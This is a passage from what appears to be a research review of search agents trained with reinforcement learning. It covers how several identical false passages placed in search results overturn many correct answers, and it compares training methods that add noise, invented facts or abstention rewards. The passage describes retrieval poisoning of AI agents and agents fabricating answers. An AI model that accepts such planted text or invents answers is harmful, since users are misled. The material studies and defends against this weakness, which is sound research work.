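With eight copies, the formula gives an error rate of 0.799 × 69.7 + 0.201 × 30.8, or about 62%. Extra copies did little harm once the agent had found the true passage. They mainly filled the top search results, and the agent stopped searching before it got past them. Agents that found the true passage may have had easier questions, so making every agent find it might not lower the error rate to 31%.

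Using a larger model did not solve this problem. Eight copies overturned 61% of correct answers for the 7B model and 63% for the 32B model. Search-R1, a version of the 7B model trained with reinforcement learning to search, did slightly worse at 66%. Yang, Zeng and Li attribute this to training on a clean collection with rewards only for correct answers, which encourages the agent to stop at the first passage that states an answer.

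This kind of training also discouraged abstaining, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned zero. When the researchers removed the evidence for an answer, the original model abstained 47% of the time. After training, it abstained only 3% to 14% of the time.

### Adding noise to reinforcement learning

Some developers already add noise when they train search agents. In Sun, Qiao and colleagues' *ZeroSearch* (2025), a language model plays the part of the search engine during training and produces either useful or noisy documents on request. The probability of noisy documents at step *i* of *m* is

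$$p_i = p_s + \frac{b^{i/m} - 1}{b - 1}(p_e - p_s)$$

It rises from *p*ₛ to *p*ₑ, slowly at first. With the default *b* of 4, it has covered only a third of the distance halfway through training.

In tests with Google search, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 34.5% when noise increased during training and 32.6% when half of the simulated results were noisy throughout. Llama-3.2-3B scored 36.1% with increasing noise and 34.8% with constant noise, although constant noise was better on three of its seven datasets. Qwen scored 32.8% when trained with real Google results. The experiment had no version without noise, so it is stronger evidence for increasing noise gradually than for using noise at all.

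Noise can also teach an agent to avoid using its search results. *SOAR* (2026) corrupted 5% of the training examples, selecting only questions the model could answer from memory, and Search-R1's rate of fabricated answers rose from 16.1% to 18.2%. This fits the account of learned trust, because memory was the better source in those examples. *SOAR*'s method, which bases rewards partly on the source of an answer, limited the increase to 0.3 points.

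Developers disagree about whether the training environment should contain errors. *MetaResearcher* (2026) adds fabricated articles that imitate respected journals and authors. *SearchGym* (2026) instead uses a verified collection of invented facts, because noisy data can make training unstable and the agent can't already know facts that were invented. If models learn from training how much to trust retrieved text, an agent trained only on such a collection should learn to believe whatever it finds.

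*EchoSpec* tries to teach an agent both to check claims and to abstain. Its training collections contain copies of true or false claims, worded identically except for the answer, so the agent can't tell which are true from their style or the number of copies. In other versions, the researchers change or remove the original evidence. The agent first learns from examples of searching past the copies, because it would otherwise do this too rarely for a reward to reinforce it.

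During reinforcement learning, a correct answer backed by the original evidence earns 1, abstaining on an answerable question earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ. If the agent has found the evidence and is right with probability *p*, it should answer when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is above 50%, while any guess is worthwhile if there is no penalty. A common training algorithm divides rewards by their spread, which cancels this penalty in groups of failed attempts. When the researchers used this division with λ at 0.1, agents soon abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions, so they removed the division.

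After this training, eight false copies overturned 29% to 31% of correct answers, 30 to 44 percentage points less than for seven released agents trained with reinforcement learning. The benefit carried over to search engines not used in training. But the agents with this new training still found the original evidence only 26% to 27% of the time, so much of the improvement probably came from declining to answer.
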